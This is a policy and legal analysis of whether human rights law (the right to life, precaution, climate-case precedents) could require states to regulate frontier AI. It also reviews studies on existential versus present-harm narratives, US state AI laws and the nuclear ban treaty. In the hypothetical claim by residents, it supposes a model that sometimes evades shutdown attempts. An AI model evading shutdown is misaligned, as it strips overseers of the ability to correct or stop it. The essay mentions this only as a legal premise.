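Druzin and colleagues may not need the stronger claim. A court could use precaution to decide how much evidence makes a threat "reasonably foreseeable" without settling precaution's wider legal status. Under the general comment, states should already pay "due regard" to precaution when protecting life from environmental harm. Applying this to AI would be a new but reasonable analogy.

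The evidence would be harder to assess than in a climate case. Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, notes that the ICJ relied mainly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research for governments. In AI, experts disagree about whether the threat of extinction exists. The nearest equivalent to the IPCC is the UN's scientific panel, which warned in July 2026 about control of highly autonomous systems. Its one preliminary report provides much less evidence than decades of climate assessments, but it may be enough to show a plausible risk.

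Lawyers also disagree about what precaution requires. The weakest version allows a government to regulate despite uncertainty but does not require it to. Even this version could help a government defend an AI safety rule that another country challenged as a barrier to trade. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists.

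The strongest version requires developers to prove that a product is safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI but concede that it lacks sufficient international support. The ICJ declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills. Since nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, such a rule would amount to a ban.

Critics such as the legal scholar John McGinnis object that regulation would sacrifice assured benefits to avoid a speculative danger. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of precaution who still accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. Sunstein would have regulators choose the cheapest measure that achieves their aim.

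The right to life also gives governments a reason not to overreact. Suppose a general halt to AI development delayed by two years a medicine that would save 50,000 lives a year:

50,000 × 2 = 100,000 deaths.

Precaution therefore supports testing, licensing and secure storage of models more readily than a complete halt, unless the danger is very large and cannot be reduced any other way.

### A claim by residents

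Suppose a company in a European country is training a frontier model. The company's tests show that the model gives amateurs substantial help with pathogens and sometimes evades attempts to shut it down. The country's safety institute has warned ministers, but no law requires a licence, outside tests or secure storage. Residents sue the government, lose in the national courts and take the case to the European Court. Britain is close to this situation, since testing there is voluntary and its safety institute warned the prime minister in November 2026 about the limits of current safety techniques.

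The best precedent is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women and several individual women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The Court ruled for the association under Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private and family life, although the women had also invoked the right to life in Article 2. It held that Article 8 entitles people to protection from serious effects of climate change on their lives, health and wellbeing.

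Claimants must first establish **standing**, the right to bring the case. The University of Victoria (2026) explains that the Convention requires applicants to be "personally and directly affected", and that general environmental damage has not been enough. In the Swiss case, individuals had to show intense exposure to harm and a pressing need for individual protection. The women who applied individually failed this test.

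Residents worried about an AI catastrophe would probably fail too. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would kill 1 per cent of a country's 10 million people. For each resident, the yearly risk of death is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000, which is lower than the risk of dying in a road accident in most countries. For the country as a whole, the expected number of deaths is

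0.001 × 100,000 = 100 a year.

The danger to the population is considerable, but no resident stands out as a victim. The Court would be more likely to let an association sue. However, it allowed the Swiss association to sue because of the special features of climate change, and it still forbids complaints on behalf of the general public. The first claimants in an AI case would have to persuade the Court that their case was similar enough to the climate one.

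**Causation.** The Court normally asks whether reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, so the residents would not have to prove that regulation would have prevented a disaster. Security rules for a dangerous model could meet the Court's test.

The government might reply that foreign companies sell equally dangerous models. This argument is weak in climate cases, because every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming. It is stronger for AI, since securing one of ten equally dangerous models would leave an attacker with nine others. But if only one company had such a model, causation would be easier to show than in any climate case, because one government could control the whole source of the danger.

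The residents' best evidence that the danger was foreseeable would be the company's test results and the institute's warning. Official statements could also help. For example, a 2023 White House research plan listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence among the long-term risks. A government that had published something similar could hardly claim that nobody had thought of the danger, but it could still argue that the risk was too remote to justify the cost of regulation.

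The European Court of Human Rights gives states some freedom to decide how to meet their obligations. In the Swiss case, it left little freedom over whether to set climate targets and much more over how to reach them. Switzerland still lost, because it had not set a national limit on emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had failed to act in good time.

A government that had never decided how much AI risk it would accept, or had repeatedly postponed its AI law, could lose for similar reasons. A government that chose licensing over a compute threshold would probably not lose over that choice. The residents would have a harder task than the Swiss association because governments had already agreed on climate goals in the Paris Agreement, whereas no treaty sets an acceptable level of AI risk.

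The Court told Switzerland to work out suitable measures with the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* reports that the Committee asked Switzerland for another report in 2026 because it had still not done enough. The women had applied to the Court in November 2020, nearly three and a half years before the judgment. An AI company could replace its model several times in that time. The Court can order urgent interim measures, but normally only when irreparable harm is imminent, which would be difficult to prove for a catastrophic AI risk.

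An association with good evidence about biological weapons would have a serious case on these facts. A case based only on loss of control would be weaker, because the claimants would have to prove a kind of danger that no court has yet assessed.

### Claimants in another country

If the claimants lived abroad and sued the country where the company trains its model, they would probably fail in the European Court. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the Court also rejected a climate case that young people in Portugal had brought against their own country and 32 others. It held that the other states had no jurisdiction over the applicants, and that the applicants should have gone to the Portuguese courts first.

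The UN Human Rights Committee interprets jurisdiction more broadly. In its general comment, it tells states to regulate activities on their territory, including those of companies based there, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people elsewhere. CGLJ's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* says this arguably goes beyond the usual test, which requires the state to control the person concerned. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view of cross-border environmental damage in 2017.

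Even then, the claimants would have to show that the effect was direct. That would be fairly easy if a model attacked a foreign hospital's computers without human instructions. But if a criminal abroad used the model's advice to make a pathogen, the government could argue that the criminal had broken the chain of responsibility.

Claims against the countries that matter most face a larger obstacle. Individuals can complain to the UN Committee only about states that have accepted a separate protocol to the covenant. Britain and the United States have not done so, and China has not ratified the covenant at all. Claimants can take Britain to the European Court, but not the United States or China. They could petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights about the United States, but the commission can only make recommendations. The United States also rejects the UN Committee's view that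 the covenant protects people abroad in this way.

Another government might do better. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that, according to the ICJ, states owe the international community as a whole a duty to protect the climate. If a similar duty existed for AI, a country could invoke it before being harmed itself. But the ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has done so for disputes in general.

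The General Assembly could avoid this problem by asking the ICJ for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change. It would not need the consent of the countries where the developers are based. The opinion would not be binding, but it would probably be the quickest way to get an answer that applied worldwide.

### Objections to using human rights law

Human rights procedures usually begin with someone whose rights a state has violated. *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (Shany, 2025) argues that many harms from AI are too dispersed and hidden for this approach to work well. Claims by associations and the duty to regulate dangerous activities partly address this problem, because they allow a court to examine the source of a danger before anyone can name its victims, provided the court accepts that AI is comparable to climate change or industrial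 hazards.

The UN Committee mentions future generations in its general comment, and the European Court stressed fairness between generations in the Swiss case, but neither gave people who do not yet exist a right to bring claims. This would matter little in most AI cases, because a disaster that threatened future people would also threaten people alive now, and the same measures would protect both.

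A court applying the right to life would mainly consider the people whom a disaster might kill. Some philosophers think extinction would be far worse than the deaths of 99 per cent of humanity, because it would also prevent all future lives. Human rights law could therefore justify strong precautions while requiring less than these philosophers think necessary.

Judges also lack the expertise to decide whether a compute threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but the Swiss judgment suggests that they do not have to. A court can ask whether the government assessed the danger, set a limit, explained it and enforced it, and leave the number to specialists. However, a government might satisfy the court with a well-written plan that did little to reduce the risk.

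Finally, existing rights may become overloaded. Shany warns against stretching them to cover problems their drafters never had in mind, and against relying on judges and expert committees to keep reinterpreting old treaties. The warning is notable because Shany was the lead author of General Comment 36. While the Committee was drafting it, Shany argued that states must deal with the causes of threats to life, since waiting would be like "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted".

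Shany proposes an international AI bill of human rights, which would begin as a non-binding text. The proposal covers access to AI, data protection, bias, transparency, manipulation, human decision-making and accountability. It does not cover catastrophe as a separate subject, so the bill would not replace the argument from the right to life.

Protecting people from mass death is close to the original purpose of the right to life, and stretches that right less than many other proposals for AI would. The right could become overloaded mainly if courts accepted weak evidence of danger. If any risk above zero created a duty to regulate, governments would have to act on every disaster someone could imagine, and the duty would soon mean very little. Requiring plausible evidence, such as test results or the findings of an official scientific panel, would keep the duty within reasonable limits.

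### What a ruling could add

No court appears to have decided whether a government violated the right to life by failing to regulate frontier AI, and no pending case is publicly known to rely on that argument. The climate cases are the closest precedents.

A successful claim could still strengthen safety law without setting a technical limit. The duty to regulate dangerous activities could require a government to make voluntary testing mandatory and let inspectors demand access to models. The state must also investigate deaths and hold those responsible to account, which would give developers a reason to keep careful records.

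Precaution may also require countries to share information. In a 2001 dispute over a nuclear fuel plant, the Law of the Sea tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and Britain to exchange information about the plant's risks. A similar ruling on AI would strengthen the network of safety institutes, whose members now share test results only "as appropriate".

Campaigners, not governments, would probably choose the forum for such a case. Druzin and colleagues recommend human rights bodies partly because they can already hear complaints, whereas a court with jurisdiction may be hard to find under other areas of international law. This is forum shopping, but its purpose would be to obtain binding safety rules.

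A ruling need not create duplicate duties for companies. An EU government could point to the AI Act as evidence that it had regulated the danger, and the court would then look for gaps. If no such law existed, the government would have to write one, and companies' obligations would come from that law.

The case would mostly occupy lawyers, who could not otherwise test models. Some technical staff would have to prepare evidence. If four specialists from a safety institute each spent a quarter of their time on the case for three years, the cost would be

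4 × 0.25 × 3 = 3 person-years,

or about 1 per cent of the working time of an institute with 100 technical staff.

Safety researchers could gain a legal means of making governments act on their findings, and human rights lawyers could gain technical evidence that they cannot produce themselves. But ministers would also have a reason to discourage frank reports, since a warning from a government's own institute could help claimants prove that the danger was foreseeable. Avoiding tests would not fully protect the government, because a court can also ask what the authorities ought to have known. A law requiring institutes to publish their main findings would make such warnings harder to suppress.

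## Does concern about one kind of harm reduce concern about another?

Courts rule only on the cases people bring, so most AI rules come from legislators and ministers, who have limited time and some reason to follow public opinion. If stories about biased software made voters less afraid of catastrophe, rights campaigners and safety campaigners would compete for the same audience. Researchers have tested part of this idea in experiments, and the recent AI laws of several American states show what politicians did.

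### The headline experiments

The largest tests are in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024, the two political scientists ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

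Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and the size of their impact.

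The existential-risk headlines had these effects:

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect on the rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
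| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With a cut-off of 0.05, about 3.5 of them (69 × 0.05) would look significant by luck alone.

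Reading about existential threats made people more inclined to think AI could cause them, and usually did not make immediate harms seem less serious. The exception is the May result for impact, a fall of 0.42 points that narrowly missed the cut-off. The larger June experiment did not repeat it. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly

0.11 ± 0.29, or −0.18 to +0.40,

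so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. That is closer to these mixed results than the article's flat title.

The more important question for rights rules is the opposite one, whether reading about immediate harms makes people worry less about catastrophe. The experiments could measure this, because the people who read about immediate harms also rated existential risks. But the article does not answer the question. It gives only a chart of each group's average ratings in June, with no effect size. Another researcher could calculate the effect from the data that Hoes and Gilardi deposited in a public archive. It would be unsafe to assume that the effect is the same in both directions,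 because participants already considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones.

Ratings are also a poor way to detect competition between concerns, because a worried person can give both dangers a ten, whereas a ranking would force a choice. Participants in the first two experiments did some ranking, but the article's main results cover only the ratings.

### Which warnings move people to act

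Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did make people choose. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question displayed four messages picked at random and asked for the most and the least compelling, with the aim of finding out what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. On average, each person saw each message

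15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3 times.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk had the lowest average. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The average for mental health was low mainly because of one unpopular message about an AI therapist.

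The researchers, who work on campaigns, come from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want to build public pressure for AI regulation, so they have an interest in finding that the right message can succeed. But they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they would not naturally have hoped for that theme to fail.

The method compares messages with one another and cannot show how many people any of them would persuade. A theme could come last even if it convinced half the country. The test also didn't measure whether a message would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition.

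The result is also weaker evidence about human rights than the paper's title might suggest. Inequality, the theme closest to discrimination, did worse than weapons of mass destruction, a central catastrophic risk. Jobs, the most successful theme, are a minor subject in both the Council of Europe's convention and the EU AI Act. A campaigner could reasonably conclude that people respond to threats to their work and children, but not that they prefer the language of rights to warnings of mass death.

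Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will produce tools that also work against catastrophes. For example, public anger about suicides after conversations with chatbots could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers. They call this "spillover" and admit that it may not happen, because politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots or opponents might dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. As evidence, they cite Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through three years of extinction warnings and rose in August 2025, after news of a teenager's suicide. They acknowledge that searches are volatile and do not predict lasting political activity.

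### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The argument that fear of extinction diverts attention from present harms is older than these experiments. Swoboda and colleagues set it out with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has the four effects already described, on investment, executives' influence, companies' public statements and legislation. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. The argument is valid, so the question is whether its premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They argue that the success of ChatGPT explains the investment boom better than talk of extinction does.

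They agree that technology executives dominate debates about their own products, but they dispute the proposed cause. Tobacco and energy companies also dominated such debates, usually by playing down the dangers, so wealth and access are enough to explain technology companies' influence.

Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. They cite Google's response in February 2024, when its chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's contracts discouraged staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. This example is weak, because a company can silence its employees about current problems while its executives talk in public about distant ones.

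On legislation, they cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as safety. They also cite California, where the governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk in a single year.

The second premise assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed, so attention to one subject takes it away from another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this in general but concede that some choices conflict. For example, someone worried about bias might spend a research budget on removing prejudice from training data, which someone worried about loss of control might consider useless.

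Their case against the distraction argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but a lack of evidence for distraction does not prove that there was none. They rely on a few political examples, search trends and the continued funding of AI ethics groups. The funding record does include some striking increases. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, soon after the most prominent extinction warnings, it gave $1.33 million over three years:

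570,000 ÷ 5 = $114,000 a year

1,330,000 ÷ 3 ≈ $443,000 a year

This donor had almost quadrupled its yearly support for the group. Funding therefore had not collapsed, but the grant might have been even larger if nobody had been talking about extinction.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Hoes and Gilardi as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This goes too far, because Hoes and Gilardi tested people who had just read five headlines, and the distraction claim is also about donors, journalists and governments.

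The opposite claim, that rights rules crowd out work on catastrophic risk, has the same form. Its first premise is that these rules take up officials' time or make politicians feel they have already dealt with AI. This is partly true of any law. The second premise is that some of that time would otherwise have gone to catastrophic risk. Supporting it requires evidence about particular institutions, which surveys of the public cannot provide.

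### Present harms that make a catastrophe more likely

Both versions of the argument treat present and future harms as separate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that present harms can help cause future ones. It uses the idea of a risk factor, which raises the chance of a disaster or weakens the response to one but would not itself destroy humanity. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push governments to build or use weapons of mass destruction.

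They argue that existing AI might act as a risk factor by changing who holds power and by damaging the information that societies depend on. A race between the United States and China could make cooperation harder, tempt both to neglect safety precautions, and increase spending on autonomous weapons. Companies may also become too powerful to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. AI surveillance also gives governments more knowledge of their citizens and more control over them.

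If this is right, a rule against mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation could reduce catastrophic risk even if its drafters never thought about catastrophe. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present the idea as a hypothesis and do not estimate the strength of any of the links. Their definition of existential risk also includes a permanent dystopia, not only mass death or loss of control, so surveillance matters more in their account.

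The strength of the links matters a great deal. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade is 1 per cent, and that disinformation raises it by a tenth, to 1.1 per cent. A rights rule that halved the effect of disinformation would lower the total by

1.1 − 1.05 = 0.05 percentage points.

A testing programme that cut the whole risk by a tenth would lower it by 0.11 points, about twice as much as the rights rule. The rule would still be worth having for other reasons, and it might be cheaper. But a government that adopted it instead of testing would be less well protected.

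The argument also covers only some rights rules. It is strongest for rules on surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power. Any link between a biased hiring program and a catastrophe is much less direct, and nobody has shown that one exists.

### Why public worry does not set budgets

Surveys of how worried people are don't measure the staffing limits that would cause work on one kind of harm to crowd out work on another. A person can become more worried about everything at once, but an agency with 100 staff can put ten more people on one task only by hiring them or taking them from another task.

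Most people also give AI a low priority. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Although 57 per cent worried about AI's effect on jobs, respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when voters give an issue low priority, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions. Lobbyists, party leaders and officials then have more influence than the average survey respondent.

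In 2025, for example, British ministers removed bias from their AI safety institute's remit, but not because the public had stopped caring about it. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study, who included 1,500 Britons, considered immediate harms such as bias more likely than existential ones.

### Four American states

State legislatures are a better place to look for crowding out, because the same members vote on both kinds of law and have a limited number of sitting days.

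| State | Rules on rights and present harms | Frontier safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| California | Laws on deepfakes, signed in 2024; privacy rules on automated decisions, in effect from January 2027 | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024; SB 53, signed in September 2025 |
| New York | New York City's bias audits for hiring software, enforced since 2023 | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, in effect from January 2027 |
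| Illinois | Law on AI in employment, in effect since January 2026 | AI Safety Measures Act, signed by September 2026 |
| Colorado | Anti-discrimination law passed in 2024, replaced by a narrower law in May 2026 | None on record |

The AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, classes New York's RAISE Act as a frontier safety law and notes that the Illinois employment law amends the state's Human Rights Act. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the Illinois safety law requires a yearly audit by an independent outside body. The report wrongly describes the RAISE Act as a law on chatbots, so its account of Illinois may also be unreliable.

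California, New York and Illinois each adopted some protection for rights or against present harms before they passed a safety law. The earlier protections did not prevent the later laws, but the order does not prove that they helped. Employers were using hiring software before anyone had built a frontier model, so legislators may just have dealt with each problem as it appeared.

California comes closest to a recorded trade-off. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it could burden the state's companies and hold back innovation. Swoboda and colleagues report that he also thought its focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might prove just as disruptive. In that second objection, he set one group of risks against another. But he did not say that the deepfake laws had made a safety law unnecessary, and a year later he signed SB 53, which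 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. At most, the dispute over which models to cover delayed a safety law by a year, and worry about the burden on companies would explain the delay equally well.

Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one. The original would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to guard against discrimination, for example in hiring and lending. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) recounts that Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and soon set up a group to revise it. Industry lobbied against the law, and the AI company xAI challenged it in federal court. The court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI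 Law*, and Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with compulsory risk management and impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. After a bad outcome, they must explain the decision and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

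Safety work did not displace these protections. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to fears of overregulation, which also motivated the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement in May 2026 to delay parts of the AI Act. There is no sign that Colorado's legislators redirected their effort to a frontier safety law. Other rights proposals failed in the same session. The Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* lists three bills to limit police access to data that could identify people, all of which legislators postponed indefinitely.

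Colorado's experience also suggests that a rights law could harm safety by provoking a backlash against AI regulation in general. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in particular, but a federal override could also remove safety laws. New York's governor still signed a safety law, the RAISE Act, later that month. If Congress does override the states, however, Colorado's law will have been part of the argument for doing so.

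The opponents of Colorado's law also did the forum shopping. xAI turned from the state legislature to a federal court, and the White House wants to move AI regulation to the national level, where Congress has passed no general AI law. Both moves would reduce companies' duties, and neither was an attempt to put safety ahead of rights.

Duplication is mostly between states. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions both take effect on 1 January 2027 but have very different thresholds for which businesses they cover. A national employer may have to comply with both. The Colorado law is less of a concern for a frontier developer because it exempts companies that do not know a customer has built their technology into a decision-making system. The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act concern the model itself, so they rarely repeat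 what a lender or employer must report.

Colorado also gave up the tools that safety regulators could most easily have adapted, which were its requirements for risk management and impact assessments. A state with these requirements has officials who know how to read the assessments, and it could extend the requirements to more dangerous systems. A notice to a rejected job applicant does little to show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The change therefore made the spillover that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for less likely.

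The replacement law still takes up officials' time, because Colorado's attorney general has to write detailed rules for it and for a new law on chatbots. In October the US Chamber of Commerce asked for a delay of at least a year after the final rules appear (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*), while the privacy group EPIC and its allies asked for stronger rules. The lawyers who read these submissions have less time for other work, but Colorado had no frontier safety law for them to enforce.

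### What a sound test would need

To find crowding out, a researcher would have to measure the scarce resource directly, through staff hours, budget lines or time in committee. Totals are more useful than shares. Suppose a committee spends half of its 10 hours on AI discussing catastrophic risk. The next year it spends only 40 per cent, but on 20 hours:

0.5 × 10 = 5 hours

0.4 × 20 = 8 hours

The share fell, yet the committee gave the subject three more hours.

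The researcher would also need to compare institutions that took on a rights law with similar ones that did not. Imagine that a state's safety team shrinks from 10 people to 9 after the state adopts a rights law, while teams in comparable states grow from 10 to 14. The estimated effect is

(9 − 10) − (14 − 10) = −5 people.

Someone who looked at the first state alone would estimate a loss of only one. The comparison works only if the teams would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is doubtful here. States that pass one AI law tend to be interested in AI generally and are more likely to pass another, which could hide crowding out. Only a few states have frontier safety laws, so even a careful study would have wide margins of error.

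An outside event that changed the amount of rights work for reasons unrelated to safety would help with the first problem. The Colorado court order came close, because it suddenly stopped enforcement of a rights law. But the law had not yet taken effect, and the attorney general's staff had no safety team to join. A better case would be an agency that enforces both kinds of law until a court blocks one of them. Its staff records from before and after the ruling would show whether anyone moved to the other kind of work.

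Researchers could also adapt the headline experiments for the officials who make these decisions. They could tell a random half of several hundred officials that a new rights law had just added to their duties, then ask all of them to divide 100 staff days among AI problems. If the half told about the law gave fewer days to catastrophic risk than the other half, that would be direct evidence of crowding out, although officials may allocate hypothetical days more freely than real ones.

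## Earlier cases from nuclear weapons and medicines

AI regulation is too new to show how rights rules affect a safety regime over ten or twenty years, but nuclear weapons and medicines have longer records. Governments and campaigners brought humanitarian arguments into nuclear arms control, which the major powers treated as a security matter. Their campaign produced a separate treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined. Governments and campaigners also made health and human rights arguments about the trade rules on drug patents, and this changed how governments interpret the existing trade agreement.

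### From humanitarian conferences to a nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article VI obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and the other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons outside the treaty. The parties hold a review conference about every five years and adopt a final document only if nobody objects.

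At the 2010 review, the parties expressed concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". *Negotiation of a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (Ritchie, Borrie and Caughley, 2017) traces the later ban to that sentence. Norway responded by hosting a conference on those consequences in Oslo in March 2013, and Mexico and Austria each held another in 2014, in Nayarit and Vienna. India and Pakistan attended all three, Britain and the United States came only to Vienna, and the other nuclear-armed states stayed away. Support grew quickly among the remaining states, from 34 signatories for a joint statement on the humanitarian dangers in October 2012 to 155 for a similar one two years later.

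After Vienna, many governments pledged to "fill the legal gap" left by the lack of a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons for everyone. When the 2015 NPT review failed, they took the idea to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can open negotiations and no state has a veto. This was forum shopping to get a stricter rule than the NPT's consensus procedure would allow.

All nine nuclear-armed states and most of their allies boycotted the talks that produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The negotiators adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, a NATO member, voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

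The ban treaty forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's. It also requires them to help people in their jurisdiction harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, in line with humanitarian and human rights law, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The treaty took effect on 22 January 2021, 90 days after the fiftieth ratification. No country with nuclear weapons has signed or joined it. By 30 November 2026 it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026).

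The parties finished their first review conference on 4 December. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they agreed by consensus to set up an international mechanism for helping victims, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

### Did the ban weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

In October 2018, the five recognised nuclear powers said in their *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* that the treaty banning nuclear weapons "contradicts, and risks undermining, the NPT" and was creating divisions that could make disarmament harder. If they are right, the ban should have made NPT review conferences go worse. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describe what blocked agreement at the last three conferences.

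| NPT review | Result | Immediate obstacle | Ban treaty at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Final document | None | Not yet under negotiation |
| 2015 | No agreement | Plans for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | Not yet under negotiation |
| 2022 | No agreement | Russia's objection to text on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine | In force |
| 2026 | No agreement | American and Iranian differences over text on Iran's nuclear programme | In force |

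The 2015 failure came two years before the ban treaty, and failure was already common. Between 1975 and 2015, five of the nine conferences (1980, 1990, 1995, 2005 and 2015) ended without an agreed review, although the one in 1995 did extend the NPT indefinitely. If each later conference had the same chance of failing, the probability of two more failures in a row would be

(5 ÷ 9)² ≈ 0.31.

Two failures are therefore too few to show that the ban made anything worse.

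The 2026 conference provides better evidence because its drafts are public. The last draft still mentioned the ban treaty. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the American delegate said the United States had been prepared to accept that draft, and the Russian delegate regretted that the conference president never put it to a decision. The reference to the ban evidently did not deter either country. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to reach consensus mainly to the Iran war, and secondarily to the five powers' resistance to serious talk of disarmament.

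The ban did add to the friction. According to *Is the NPT too big to fail?* (Gaillot, 2026), Russia accused the ban's members of having "instrumentalized" humanitarian arguments, and several nuclear powers and their allies opposed any mention of the ban. The humanitarian language also became weaker. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, found that, across successive drafts, "any use" of nuclear weapons became "the use" and then "nuclear war", a term that might leave out a single strike.

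The ban may have contributed to that change. The nuclear powers had accepted the phrase "any use" in 2010, and had more reason to resist it after campaigners based a treaty on it. But the drafts also lost passages on no first use and on a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, which expired in February 2026. The nuclear powers had reasons to oppose those passages even without the ban.

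Supporters of the ban reply that frustration with the NPT led to it, and the order of events supports them. They also argue that a ban helps fulfil the NPT's promise of disarmament in Article VI, as the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* explains. The campaigners' *Briefing Note on NPT TPNW Complementarity* adds that the ban's parties have continued to call for full implementation of the NPT and to take part in its reviews. There is no record of a country leaving the NPT to rely on the ban alone.

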